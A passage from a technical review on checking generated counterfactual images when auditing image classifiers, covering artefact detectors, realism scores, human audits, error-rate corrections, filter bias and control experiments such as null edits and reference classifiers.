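Pérez-García and colleagues also warn that the filter makes the results depend on a "potentially biased model". RadEdit's generator uses BioViL-T's text encoder to process prompts, so the generator and the filter may make the same errors about what a term means. Stable Diffusion likewise uses a CLIP text encoder, so it may share errors with a CLIP filter. Marwood and colleagues' figures for nails imply that a CLIP filter would have rejected a larger share of the real photographs than of the generated images.

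### Detectors that mark the faulty region

An artefact detector looks for drawing errors and does not need the prompt. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffDoctor*, trained one that gives every pixel a value from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to belong to an artefact. People marked the faulty areas in a set of generated images, and training minimised the squared difference between the predicted map Ĉ and the marked map C:

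(1/N) Σ ‖Ĉ(xᵢ) − C(xᵢ)‖²

The map helps a researcher decide whether a fault matters. A deformed mouth spoils an image meant to test a smile classifier, but garbled text on a distant shop sign may be harmless.

Most of the hands in earlier collections of marked images were malformed, so detectors trained on those collections learned a shortcut and flagged almost every hand, even correct ones. Wang and colleagues added real photographs as examples without faults, then used better generators to produce correct images of the subjects that earlier generators had usually drawn badly. They labelled about 2,000 of the hardest images manually and used the detector to label the rest, for a total of more than a million. Their false-alarm score, where lower is better, fell from 7.0 to 2.2 on test images that included difficult generated ones, and from 6.1 to 0.4 on real photographs.

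The detector covers distorted shapes, impossible content such as extra limbs, and watermarks. It does not cover faults that take reasoning to notice, such as an object floating without support. It also cannot detect a correlated change such as a new haircut, because a well-drawn haircut is not an artefact.

The same detector can help improve a generator. Wang and colleagues adjusted the generator FLUX.1 to produce images with lower artefact values. The share of images with at least one pixel above 0.5 fell from 82.7% to 22.0%. Two general quality scores hardly changed. ImageReward, which predicts human preferences, went from 1.179 to 1.183, and a CLIP score for agreement with the prompt went from 35.5 to 35.6. When 24 people compared images from before and after the adjustment, they preferred the later images on artefacts in 64% of comparisons. So the artefacts did decrease, but the drop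 may be smaller than the detector's count indicates, because the training aimed to lower that count.

When the researchers adjusted FLUX.1 with a weaker detector that flagged nearly all faces and limbs, the generator ended up producing blurred images, which the detector accepted. A counterfactual search that penalises artefacts could likewise produce images with artefacts that its detector misses, so researchers should screen the results with a different detector.

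Simpler detectors judge the image as a whole. In *Synthetic Counterfactual Faces*, Ramesh, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier to separate the CLIP embeddings of distorted and clean faces. They made the distorted training examples by setting the strength of their edits too high, and set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 97% of the distorted faces in a human-labelled sample. When they later inspected 751 faces that had passed all their filters, only 11 were distorted.

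Researchers can also ask a general vision-language model to list an image's flaws. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Synthetic Image Detection through Diffusion Timestep Ensembling*, had GPT-4o sort the flaws in generated images into 14 categories and then checked its answers by hand. They removed 30.1% to 67.4% of the results as baseless, depending on the generator. Newer models may do better, but researchers should compare a model's answers with people's before using it as a screen.

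Detectors that distinguish generated images from real ones serve a different purpose. Wu and colleagues built one that correctly classified 98.9% of ordinary test images, but it would be useless for screening images in a generative explanation. Because those images are generated, it would reject almost all of them, including those that show exactly what the researcher asked for.

### Distance to real images

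A researcher can also look up the real photographs most similar to a generated image. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, did this to explain individual mistakes. An ImageNet classifier labelled one of their generated images, intended to show a mushroom, as "snail". They compared images by their activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer and found the ten training photographs closest to the generated image. All ten showed snails, with human skin or grass in the background, and the nearest photographs of mushrooms had neither. The researchers concluded that the classifier associates skin and grass with snails.

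The same distances could serve as a screen, with a large distance to every photograph counting as a warning. But distances in the target classifier's layers measure similarity as that classifier represents it, so the mushroom image lies close to real photographs of snails whether or not it shows a mushroom. A separate network would avoid this problem, though it may still place a six-fingered hand close to normal hands.

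FID compares whole sets of images. A standard network computes a list of features for every image. The program then takes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in the real set (r) and the generated set (g), and computes

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A single image has no covariance, so FID cannot assess it, and a few bad images barely change the result for a set. If one image in a hundred lies at distance D from the real mean and the others match the real set, the generated mean moves by D/100 and the first term rises by only D²/10,000.

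A good FID is not evidence of realism, because a set of generated images can have a better FID than a set of real photographs. Wiles and colleagues collected generated images that two ImageNet classifiers got wrong, and measured their distance from ImageNet's test photographs. The two sets had FIDs of 48.3 and 53.9. ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, had an FID of 56.6. The researchers correctly concluded that their images resemble ImageNet more than ImageNet-A does.

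### Realism scores that rank generated images above photographs

Other models, trained on people's ratings of generated pictures, score one image at a time. Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (*Pinpoint Counterfactuals*, 2024) applied three of these scores to real photographs and to four kinds of synthetic image. The first kind came from their own method, which changes the apparent gender of people in photographs by redrawing only their visible skin. The others were images that Stable Diffusion generated from captions and images from two published collections of synthetic counterfactuals.

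| Images | Human Preference Score | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.12 | 3.76 | −2.12 | – |
| Only the skin redrawn | 0.11 | 3.61 | −2.20 | 17.02 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.17 | 3.79 | −1.41 | 32.59 |
| Social Counterfactuals | 0.16 | 4.49 | −2.11 | 54.86 |
| COCO-Counterfactuals | 0.11 | 3.69 | −2.19 | 39.28 |

Higher scores are better, except for FID. Stable Diffusion's images and Social Counterfactuals score higher than the real photographs on all three scales, although some margins are tiny. Sirotkin and colleagues suspect that the scores respond too much to local detail and too little to content. A simpler explanation is that people often prefer a clean, well-lit picture to an ordinary snapshot, so a model trained on their preferences does not measure realism. Under either explanation, a high score does not show that an image could be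 a photograph.

FID ranks the images with only the skin redrawn first, which fits Sobieski and colleagues' observation that unchanged pixels improve FID. Some of the gap probably arises because the two published collections also show different scenes from the reference photographs. CMMD, a newer measure of the distance between sets, ranks Stable Diffusion's images first, with 0.25 against 0.36 for the redrawn ones, so even measures that compare sets give different answers about which images are the most realistic.

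### Asking people what each image shows

The most direct check is to have people look at the images. Wiles and colleagues used Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, to generate ten images for each of 200 ImageNet classes. Of the 2,000 images, 3.95% did not show the right class, and 1.45% showed something from the wrong family in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. For example, some requests for an ocarina, a wind instrument, produced a maraca. Porcupine was the only class that Imagen systematically got wrong.

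The audit also shows why automatic filters aren't enough to identify wrong images. An image generated for "there is a lemon slice on the side of the salt shaker" contained a lemon but no visible salt shaker. A filter that scores overall agreement with the prompt could still rate it highly, because the lemon matches part of the text.

Edited faces fail much more often. Ramesh and colleagues applied 19 edits, such as adding glasses or a beard, to 4,800 generated faces, which gave 91,200 edited images. Their automatic filters removed distorted faces, failed edits and edits that also changed another listed attribute. Only 15,542 images, or 17%, passed. People then approved 75% of a sample of 751 of these. The criteria were strict, but two choices raised the approval rate. The researchers counted a face as valid if one annotator's answers met the criteria, and they gave rejected faces a second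 round without rechecking the accepted ones.

Researchers can correct the labels of images with the wrong attributes instead of discarding them. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, did this when testing classifiers that predict gender from a face. They used a GAN to make grids of faces in which, for example, skin tone changes along one axis and hair length along the other. They learned the directions for these changes from an initial set of faces labelled by people rather than by a classifier, whose own biases would affect the method.

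People then also labelled the faces in the finished grids, and the researchers compared the classifiers' answers with those labels. If the generator draws a woman when the request was for a man, the image becomes a correctly labelled test image of a woman. When attributes change together, such as hair becoming longer whenever skin becomes darker, the researchers can use the labels to compare faces with similar hair. But they can only adjust for attributes that people have labelled, and nobody can label a faint texture they don't see.

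*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) extended the approach to systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Generated faces don't belong to real people, so human judges had to supply the right answers. Nine people rated each of 48,000 pairs of faces on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". Their ratings did not differ significantly between the faces' demographic groups. If the generator had changed people's identity more often when editing Black faces, for example, the recognition systems' errors on those faces would have looked like bias.

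The researchers also had people rate age, expression, skin type, perceived gender and uncanniness. Unlike Balakrishnan and colleagues earlier, they learned the race and gender directions from an automatic classifier's labels. They used the later human ratings to check what those directions actually changed.

Even with human labels, synthetic tests still need to be compared with real ones. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of synthetic face datasets, found too few such comparisons in the synthetic benchmarks it covered. It recommends repeating each evaluation on different parts of a dataset and reporting how much the results vary.

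### Correcting the error rate

When some wrong images remain, a researcher can still calculate how much they could have affected the result. The following calculation is an illustration. Let s be the share of images that are out of class and e the classifier's observed error rate, counting every answer other than the requested class as an error. Let r be the true error rate on the images that do show the class. Finally, let q be the share of out-of-class images that the test counts as errors. Then

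e = (1 − s)r + sq

r = (e − sq) / (1 − s)

If nobody has measured q, it could be anything from 0 to 1. At q = 1, the classifier never gives the requested label to an out-of-class image, and every such image inflates the error rate. At q = 0, it always gives the requested label, and they all deflate it. The true rate therefore lies between

(e − s)/(1 − s), or zero if that is negative, and e/(1 − s), capped at 1.

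With s = 3.95%, the overall figure from the audit by Wiles and colleagues, an observed error rate of 10% means a true rate between 6.3% and 10.4%. An observed rate of 4% means a true rate between 0.05% and 4.2%, so generator errors could account for almost all of the observed errors.

A good classifier usually rejects an image of the wrong object, so q is often close to 1 and the true rate is close to the lower limit. But q can be small when the classifier and the generator make the same mistake. For example, a CLIP-based classifier might accept as nails most of the screws that Stable Diffusion generates when prompted for nails.

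Researchers can narrow the range by labelling only the images counted as errors. The share of all images that are both out of class and counted as errors is sq, so this step determines the numerator. The remaining uncertainty is in the denominator and matters little when s is small. This can save a lot of work. Wiles and colleagues generated 9.1 million images of Persian cats to find 20 that a classifier labelled "snow leopard", so annotators would need to check only those 20. The annotators should not know how the classifier answered, and the researcher should mix in some images that it labelled correctly. Otherwise the annotators may look for reasons to excuse the classifier.

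The correction assumes that the right images appear in their natural proportions. In the researchers' count of 100 images, about 9% of Imagen's crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated 1 in 10,000 in nature. A blue crayfish is still a crayfish, so s does not include it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier fails on every blue crayfish and on 0.5% of the others. Its error rate would be about 9.5% on the generated images and 0.51% in nature. To correct this, the researcher has to measure the error rates for blue crayfish and the others separately, then weight the two rates by how common each group is in nature.

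### Why each subgroup needs its own measurement

An average value of s can badly mislead a researcher who compares subgroups. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier's observed error rate is 12% on subgroup A and 5% on subgroup B. If s is 3.95% for both, the true rates are 8.4–12.5% for A and 1.1–5.2% for B, so the classifier is worse on A. But if the generator gets 9% of A's images wrong and 1% of B's, the ranges become 3.3–13.2% for A and 4.0–5.1% for B. These ranges overlap, so the classifier might even be better on A.

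The faces that Ramesh and colleagues tested show much larger differences. For most combinations of edit and demographic group, they had people check five edited faces that had passed the filters. For thick beards, the checkers approved all five White men and none of the East Asian women. For the edit that makes a face younger, they approved no Black faces, but three of the five White men and three of the five White women. Five faces are too few for a precise rate, but an average over all groups would clearly be wrong for some. Ramesh and colleagues dropped the 24 combinations in which fewer than half of the faces were valid, which raised the approval rate to 84.6%.

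The results of Wiles and colleagues also show that the average does not apply to every class. Their search ignores mistakes within a WordNet family, so the matching value of s is 1.45%. Yet the classifier's error rates on plain images of Persian cats, flies and crayfish were only 0.11%, 0.48% and 0.93%. If 1.45% of those images had shown the wrong family and the classifier had rejected them all, each error rate would have been at least 1.45%. Either Imagen draws these three classes better than average, or the classifier accepts some images it should reject.

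The value of s can also change when the prompt is more detailed. For "crayfish in a net", the error rate rose from 0.93% to 6.31%. The classifier may be ignoring the crayfish, or the generator may sometimes draw a net with no visible crayfish. The researcher cannot tell these explanations apart by auditing plain crayfish images, and so needs to label images from the detailed prompt as well.

Measuring s for each subgroup can take hundreds of images. If all ten images in a sample are correct, the true share of wrong images could still be as high as 26%, because a generator with that error rate would produce ten correct images in a row about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that s is below 1%, a researcher needs 299 images, all of them correct. The audit's ten images per class are therefore enough to reveal a class like porcupine, but not to show that any other class is reliable.

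### Taking the median

PromptAttack tests more than a thousand subgroups, which makes it impractical to label hundreds of images for each. Metzen and colleagues instead chose an estimate that a few wrong images barely affect. They define an image's loss as 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the requested class, and take the median loss over 16 images:

R(z) ≈ median of 1 − f(y | xᵢ)

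Suppose 13 of the 16 images show the right class and have a loss of 0.05 each, while the other three show something else and have a loss of 0.99 each. The mean loss is 0.23, which suggests a problem with the classifier, but the median is 0.05.

The median fails when most of the images are out of class. If nine of the 16 are out of class, it jumps to 0.99 and the subgroup looks like a severe classifier failure. At the overall error rate in the audit by Wiles and colleagues, this would practically never happen by chance. But if the generator got 30% of the images wrong, about 2.6% of subgroups would have nine or more wrong images out of 16. Across the 1,230 subgroups that PromptAttack tested for minivans, that would produce about 32 false alarms, which would rank near the top. Metzen and colleagues report that giving the class name more weight in the prompt was enough to prevent false alarms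 in their tests, but too much weight caused artefacts.

The median can also hide real failures. VGG16 labelled a quarter of the orange minivans in snowy forests "snowplow". If PromptAttack had recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong, the median would have been zero. It found the subgroup because it uses probabilities, and the probability of "snowplow" can rise even in images that VGG16 labels correctly. The median would still miss a rare mistake made with high confidence, because the wrong label's probability would stay low in most images.

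This matters most for serious mistakes, even uncommon ones. In another test, a classifier labelled as apes up to 25% of the images for some groups of people, such as old African men with long hair. For such mistakes, a researcher can use the median to choose which subgroups to inspect, but should then label the images and report the corrected error rate.

### How discarding images can bias the result

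A filter changes which images the researcher tests. This doesn't bias the error rate if the filter discards valid images regardless of how the target classifier responds to them. But filters are often vision models too and may have trouble with the same images as the target classifier.

Suppose a classifier gets 10% of valid images wrong. The filter keeps 90% of the valid images that the classifier gets right but only half of those it gets wrong, because unusual poses and poor lighting confuse both models. Among the images that remain, the error rate is

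(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.9) = 5.8%

The filter has hidden almost half of the problem, even though every image it kept is valid. In the extreme case, a researcher uses the target classifier itself to remove images that don't show the requested class, and the classifier's measured error rate falls to zero. A CLIP filter comes close to this when the target classifier is also built on CLIP.

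Generated images are often too easy for classifiers even before filtering. One classifier misclassified fewer than 1% of plain generated images in each of three classes, Persian cats, flies and crayfish, but 16%, 8% and 18% of ImageNet's test photographs of them. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces more typical examples than those in the test set. A filter that prefers typical images would widen this gap.

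A filter can also remove the images a study is meant to test. The earlier artefact detectors that flagged almost every hand, for example, would remove nearly all the images from an audit of hands. If a filter is stricter with one demographic group than with another, the surviving images of the two groups may differ in age or lighting, and the researcher may mistake the effect of that difference for bias in the classifier.

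Liang and colleagues reduced this last risk by selecting faces in matched sets, each containing six versions of the same face, one for every combination of two genders and three races. An annotator judged how realistic each version looked and whether it showed the intended race and gender, and kept 300 of the 1,000 sets. If one version failed, the whole set was rejected, so every group kept a version of the same starting faces. The selection may still favour faces with stereotypical features, since these are the easiest to recognise as the intended race or gender.

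They also found that they could remove some faults without discarding the image. Stray fingers sometimes appeared beside a face, so they replaced everything except the head with white. Few photographs have such a background, however, and it could itself affect a classifier that sees the whole picture.

A researcher can measure a filter's bias by keeping the images it rejects and having people label a random sample of them. The researcher then compares the classifier's error rate on the rejected images that people judged valid with its error rate on valid images that passed. If the rate is much higher on the rejected images, the filter has been removing the failures that the study was meant to find.

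## Control experiments that separate the generator's effect from the classifier's

An image can contain changes that neither filters nor people detect. Researchers can measure how much these changes matter with control experiments, in which they repeat the test with one thing altered, such as the edit, the classifier or the generator, and compare the results.

### The null edit

The simplest control is the null edit. If x₀ is the unedited copy that the generator makes of an image x, the score change after a real edit splits into two parts:

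f(x_edit) − f(x) = [f(x₀) − f(x)] + [f(x_edit) − f(x₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of the generator alone. Only the second can be an effect of the edit.

In a hypothetical example, passing chest X-rays through a generator lowers a classifier's score by 0.10 if they show a disease and by 0.02 if they don't. If a diseased X-ray scores 0.80 and its edited version scores 0.50, the generator accounts for 0.10 of the 0.30 drop. Because the generator's effect is uneven, even an edit that did nothing would appear to lower the score by 0.08 more in diseased X-rays than in healthy ones. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) explains chest X-ray classifiers with an autoencoder. It keeps the autoencoder's own changes out of its heat maps by comparing each edited image with the reconstructed X-ray instead of the original.

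In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) ran a null edit on a newer generator. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays, to add and remove diseases and medical devices. When they rebuilt X-rays without any edit, the changes in the classifier's raw scores were "close to zero". This result is hard to use because they give no figures, and an average near zero can come from large rises and falls that cancel out. It would be more useful to report the average absolute change, the share of images whose label changed, and the same figures for the real edits.

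PRISM's rebuilt X-rays also lost the small text in their corners. The loss evidently had little effect on this classifier, but it could greatly affect one that recognises a hospital by its markers. A null edit therefore tests only one generator with one classifier, and researchers need to repeat it for each new pair.

Checking rebuilt images by eye is not enough, because an image can look faithful to the original and still get a different label from the classifier. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) relied on visual inspection of rebuilt handwritten digits and found them faithful. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) rebuilt ImageNet photographs using only a classifier's output. The results look much like the originals, but an adversarially robust classifier gave the same label to only 54% of the rebuilt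 images whose originals it had labelled correctly. This is an extreme case, because an editing generator starts from far more information.

### Training a generator to preserve the classifier's output

StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style* (2021), makes the null edit part of the generator's training. It trains a GAN to explain one particular classifier C and penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs on the original x and the rebuilt image x′:

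L = D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)] = Σ p′ₖ log(p′ₖ / pₖ)

Here pₖ and p′ₖ are the probabilities of class k for the original and the rebuilt image. The sum is zero when the two probabilities are equal for every class.

The researchers compared StylEx with a version that knew nothing about the classifier. For each, they altered up to ten influential features and counted how often the classifier's answer changed:

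| Classifier | Without classifier-specific training | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Without StylEx's classifier-based training, the generator produced only retinas that the classifier labeled healthy. It left out the small signs of disease, so no edit to its images could reveal that the classifier used them. The training made little difference for age, which affects the whole face. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the training penalty, because StylEx also gives the generator the classifier's output as an input.

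If the generator was trained to minimise the null-edit effect, a small effect is weaker evidence that it preserves the right features. In principle, the generator could add a faint pattern that produces the right score instead of redrawing the signs of disease. Running the null edit on new images with a separately trained classifier would help detect this, since the pattern may not have the same effect on another network.

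### The composition test

Researchers who build causal models of images use a formal version of the null edit called composition. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, write an editing model as a function H(x, a, a*), where a lists the image's present attributes and a* the requested ones. If the two lists are the same, an ideal model returns x unchanged. They apply this null edit m times and measure the distance d from the original:

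composition = d(x, H⁽ᵐ⁾(x, a, a))

Repeated passes reveal damage too slight to notice after one. On coloured handwritten digits, a variational autoencoder scored 5.98 after one pass and 17.36 after ten. A version that ignored the original image and drew a new digit with the same attributes scored 19.04, so little of the original handwriting survived ten passes. A researcher who makes several edits in a row should use a null edit with the same number of passes as the control.

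Monteiro and colleagues measure d in pixels, but a classifier can respond strongly to a barely visible pixel change. To test an explanation, a researcher should also compare the classifier's outputs, as StylEx does.

The test is harder to define for generators that use guidance, because guidance strengthens whatever the prompt describes and can alter the image even when the prompt is unchanged. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves composition out of its evaluation for this reason. Turning guidance off gives a better copy but tests a process the real edit doesn't use. For an explanation, the sensible null edit keeps the real edit's guidance, masks and number of steps and leaves out only the requested change.

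### What a null edit misses

*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a program that returns every image untouched would pass any null edit perfectly. Monteiro and colleagues tested such a program. It had a perfect composition score of zero, but when they asked for a different digit, the image showed the requested digit only 10.5% of the time, which is about chance.

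Some editing methods pass a null-edit test almost automatically. RadEdit's inversion reproduces the compressed X-ray by construction, so its null edit measures only compression error, regardless of how good its edits are. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) used another nearly exact inversion in a method called TIME. The inversion recovered the original photographs, but many of them were then hard to modify. When TIME edited street scenes to switch a driving classifier's answer between "stop" and "move forward", it altered most of the picture.

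Correlated changes are the most serious gap because they appear only when the researcher requests an edit. When Kumar and colleagues removed cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) from X-rays, their generator also removed the patient's pacemaker. The pacemaker stayed when they removed a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) from an X-ray that showed both conditions. In another case, removing medical devices made the patient look more female.

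Monteiro and colleagues measured this gap. They coloured the digits so that the hue depended on the digit in 99% of the training images and was random in the rest. They trained one autoencoder on these images and another on the same images resampled to break the link between digit and hue. The two autoencoders scored almost the same on the null edit, at 6.68 and 6.67. But when the researchers changed only the digit, the hue was off by 8.52 percentage points on average with the first autoencoder and 2.31 with the second.

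Making an edit and then undoing it tests a little more. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) measures this reversibility as the distance between the original and the image after both steps:

d(x, H(H(x, a, a*), a*, a))

Reversing an edit can reveal details that the edit destroyed. But a generator that removes a pacemaker along with an enlarged heart may also restore both together, and the test would then miss the error. Reversibility differed only slightly between the two autoencoders trained on digits (8.89 and 8.42). *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes comparing the result of making several edits in sequence with the result of making them all at once. If the results differ, at least one of the two procedures has changed something that nobody requested.

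### Matched irrelevant edits

Another control is to keep the same generator and settings but change something that should not affect the answer. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017) used a similar control for attacks on image generators. Adding random noise of the same magnitude as the attack did not significantly change the reconstructed images, so the size of the disturbance could not explain why the attack worked.

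In a hypothetical example, suppose removing make-up lowers a smile classifier's score by 0.30 and a null edit lowers it by 0.05. The researcher also changes the shirt colour, an earring and the wallpaper in separate edits, each altering the image about as much as the make-up edit did. If these irrelevant edits lower the score by 0.12 on average, then redrawing part of an image lowers the score more than the null edit suggested, and only about 0.18 of the original drop is specific to the make-up edit.

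Several irrelevant edits are better than one, because the spread of their effects shows how large an effect can arise by chance. If the make-up edit were no different from 19 irrelevant edits, it would have the largest effect one time in 20.

The closest published work is *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), which tests whether classifiers depend on things that don't define the class. A language model changes one element of a photograph's caption, such as the background or an adjective, but leaves the class name alone. Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match, and the researchers record how far accuracy falls for each type of edit. They found, for example, that one classifier's ability to recognise a dog sled depended heavily on the breed of dog.

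These edits are not matched in size. LANCE adjusts its settings for each image, and larger changes, such as a new background, need settings that preserve less of the original. If accuracy falls more after background edits than after adjective edits, the classifier may depend more on backgrounds, or the generator may have redrawn more of the picture. A matched comparison would use edits that alter similar areas by similar amounts.

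In RadEdit's pneumothorax test, the classifier might classify an editing artefact as a collapsed lung. A suitable control would be to take X-rays that show neither a pneumothorax nor a drain and redraw a region of the same size with the same prompt. If the classifier then began to predict pneumothorax, the artefact would be the cause.

An irrelevant edit does not reproduce the correlated changes that come with the relevant one. Removing make-up might also alter the hair, which changing a shirt does not do. A researcher who knows what else changed can measure its effect by changing that feature alone. PRISM can remove medical devices without removing the disease, so it could show how far the cardiomegaly score falls when only the pacemaker disappears. The control edit must also be irrelevant to the classifier. If the smile classifier does use shirt colour, subtracting the effect of the shirt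 edit hides part of the make-up effect.

### A reference classifier

Researchers can also change the classifier instead of the images, by testing the same images on a reference classifier believed not to have the suspected flaw. If artefacts make the edited images hard to classify, the reference classifier should also have low accuracy on them. Metzen and colleagues used this reasoning when they compared VGG16's "snowplow" predictions with ConvNeXt-B's.

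Pérez-García and colleagues made the comparison in their RadEdit experiments. For COVID-19, they trained the target classifier on positive X-rays from one collection, BIMCV, and negative ones from another, MIMIC-CXR, so that it could score well by recognising which collection an image came from. They trained the reference classifier on positive and negative cases from BIMCV alone. For pneumothorax, they trained the target classifier on CANDID-PTX, where drains almost always accompany the disease. They used SIIM-ACR for the reference classifier and trained it to outline the pneumothorax as well as detect it.

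The researchers then tested all four on real X-rays and on X-rays that RadEdit had edited to remove the disease but keep the misleading feature. The figures are mean accuracies with standard deviations over five runs.

| Classifier | Real X-rays | Edited X-rays | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, target | 99.1% ± 0.2 | 5.5% ± 2.1 | 93.6 |
| COVID-19, reference | 74.4% ± 3.0 | 76.0% ± 7.7 | −1.6 |
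| Pneumothorax, target | 93.3% ± 0.6 | 17.9% ± 3.7 | 75.4 |
| Pneumothorax, reference | 93.7% ± 1.3 | 81.7% ± 7.1 | 12.0 |

Pérez-García and colleagues conclude that artefacts did not cause the target classifiers' failures, since the reference classifiers coped with the same images.

A reference classifier should not be trained on images from the generator being tested. Kumar and colleagues' original classifier kept detecting medical devices in X-rays after PRISM had removed them. After they retrained it with PRISM's images added, it correctly classified the edited X-rays as device-free. It may have learned what devices look like, or to treat traces of the generator as a sign that no device is present. Its accuracy at detecting devices in real X-rays rose only from 0.86 to 0.88, which is not enough to show which it learned.

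### The difference of differences

For pneumothorax, the target classifier's accuracy fell by 75.4 points and the reference classifier's by 12.0. The difference between the two falls is

75.4 − 12.0 = 63.4 points

The reference classifier's drop is meant to estimate the damage from editing, and any extra drop in the target classifier is attributed to its reliance on drains.

To see what this assumes, split each classifier's fall D into three parts: R, its reliance on the misleading feature; A, the effect of artefacts; and C, the effect of testing on a different mix of healthy and diseased cases. With t for the target and r for the reference,

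D_t − D_r = (R_t − R_r) + (A_t − A_r) + (C_t − C_r)

The 63.4 points equal the target classifier's reliance on drains only if artefacts and the change of mix affect both classifiers equally and the reference classifier does not rely on drains. If the reference classifier relies on them even a little, 63.4 is too low.

Variation between runs is unlikely to explain the result. If the four accuracies vary independently, the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.6² + 3.7² + 1.3² + 7.1²), or about 8 points.

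Pérez-García and colleagues also tested two models that outline the lungs, one trained mostly on healthy patients and a reference model trained on varied ones. Here the same subtraction removes most of the effect. After RadEdit added pacemakers, the Dice score fell by 12.4 points for the first model and 8.2 for the reference, a difference of 4.2. After it added consolidation, the scores fell by 11.5 and 7.4 points. A researcher who reported only the first model's results would have attributed the whole of each fall to its narrow training. But the reference model's scores fell about two-thirds as much, either because the edits had moved the lung borders or because pacemakers and consolidation make any lung harder to outline.

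### Accuracy on negative cases only

Every edited X-ray in the two classifier tests is supposed to be free of the disease, so accuracy on them is the share of healthy cases that the classifier recognises, called specificity. Accuracy on the real X-rays also depends on sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it recognises:

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

where π is the share of diseased cases. The table therefore subtracts one quantity from another.

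This hardly matters for the COVID-19 target classifier. Its real test set held 384 positive and 500 negative X-rays, so an accuracy of 99.1% means about eight errors. Even if all eight were on negative X-rays, its specificity was still 98.4%, so it fell by at least 92.9 points.

The reference classifier's figures are much less clear. If its sensitivity on the real X-rays was 90%, an accuracy of 74.4% implies a specificity of 62%, and its 76.0% on the edited X-rays is 14 points higher. If its sensitivity was 60%, its specificity was 85%, and 76.0% is 9 points lower. The closeness of 74.4% and 76.0% could be a coincidence. The real negative cases also came from MIMIC-CXR, which this classifier had not seen in training. A fairer comparison would use real negative X-rays from BIMCV, but the researchers used those only for training and validation.

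The same correction is possible for pneumothorax. If no more than half of the real test X-rays showed the disease, the target classifier's specificity was at least 86.6% and the reference classifier's at least 87.4%. The difference of differences then lies between 50 and 76 points, which is a wide range, but the target classifier does far worse even at the low end.

### Artefacts that affect only one classifier

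The subtraction also fails if an artefact affects the target classifier but not the reference. The two pneumothorax classifiers differ in their training data, architecture and task. A network that has to outline the collapsed lung may rely less on texture elsewhere, so an artefact could change the other classifier's output without affecting this network's.

Pérez-García and colleagues suggest that when a generator edits X-rays from a collection it was not trained on, it makes them look more like its training images. The generator was trained on MIMIC-CXR but not on BIMCV or CANDID-PTX. In the COVID-19 test, this artefact would make the edited X-rays look more like MIMIC-CXR, the source of all the target classifier's negative cases, and so push the classifier towards the correct answer. The classifier still got only 5.5% right, so this artefact is an unlikely cause of the failure.

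Drift is harder to rule out in the pneumothorax test, where the same drift would move the X-rays away from the only collection the target classifier was trained on. The reference classifier was not trained on that collection, so the drift should harm its performance less. The researchers saw only minor artefacts in RadEdit's images, so drift is unlikely to explain the whole 63-point gap, but it could explain part of it.

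The reference classifier's 12-point fall is just as hard to interpret. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute it to a mild remaining reliance on drains. Artefacts could also have caused it, or RadEdit may have left part of the pneumothorax behind in some X-rays, in which case "pneumothorax" was the right answer. Having a radiologist examine the X-rays this classifier got wrong would help separate failed edits from the other two causes.

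### A second generator

A finding that depends on one generator's faults may disappear with a different generator. Many methods allow generators to be swapped. For example, *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) presents a method designed so that the generator and classifier need not share training data.

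Even a modest change to the generator can alter an explanation. Cohen and colleagues varied the size of their autoencoder's compressed code while explaining the same classifier's prediction of an enlarged heart. With a large code, the edits were scattered spots that did not clearly change the disease. With a smaller code, the edits changed the heart's size, but a code that was too small lost details such as the ribs. The decoder also affected how far they could move the classifier's prediction. Raw score changes from two generators are therefore not comparable, and it is better to compare each generator's relevant edit with its own null and irrelevant edits.

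Agreement is convincing only to the extent that the generators make different errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two generators has a 20% chance of producing a particular false effect. If their errors are independent, both will produce it 4% of the time. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the chance is

0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

which is 16.8% for ρ = 0.8. In that case the second generator adds almost nothing.

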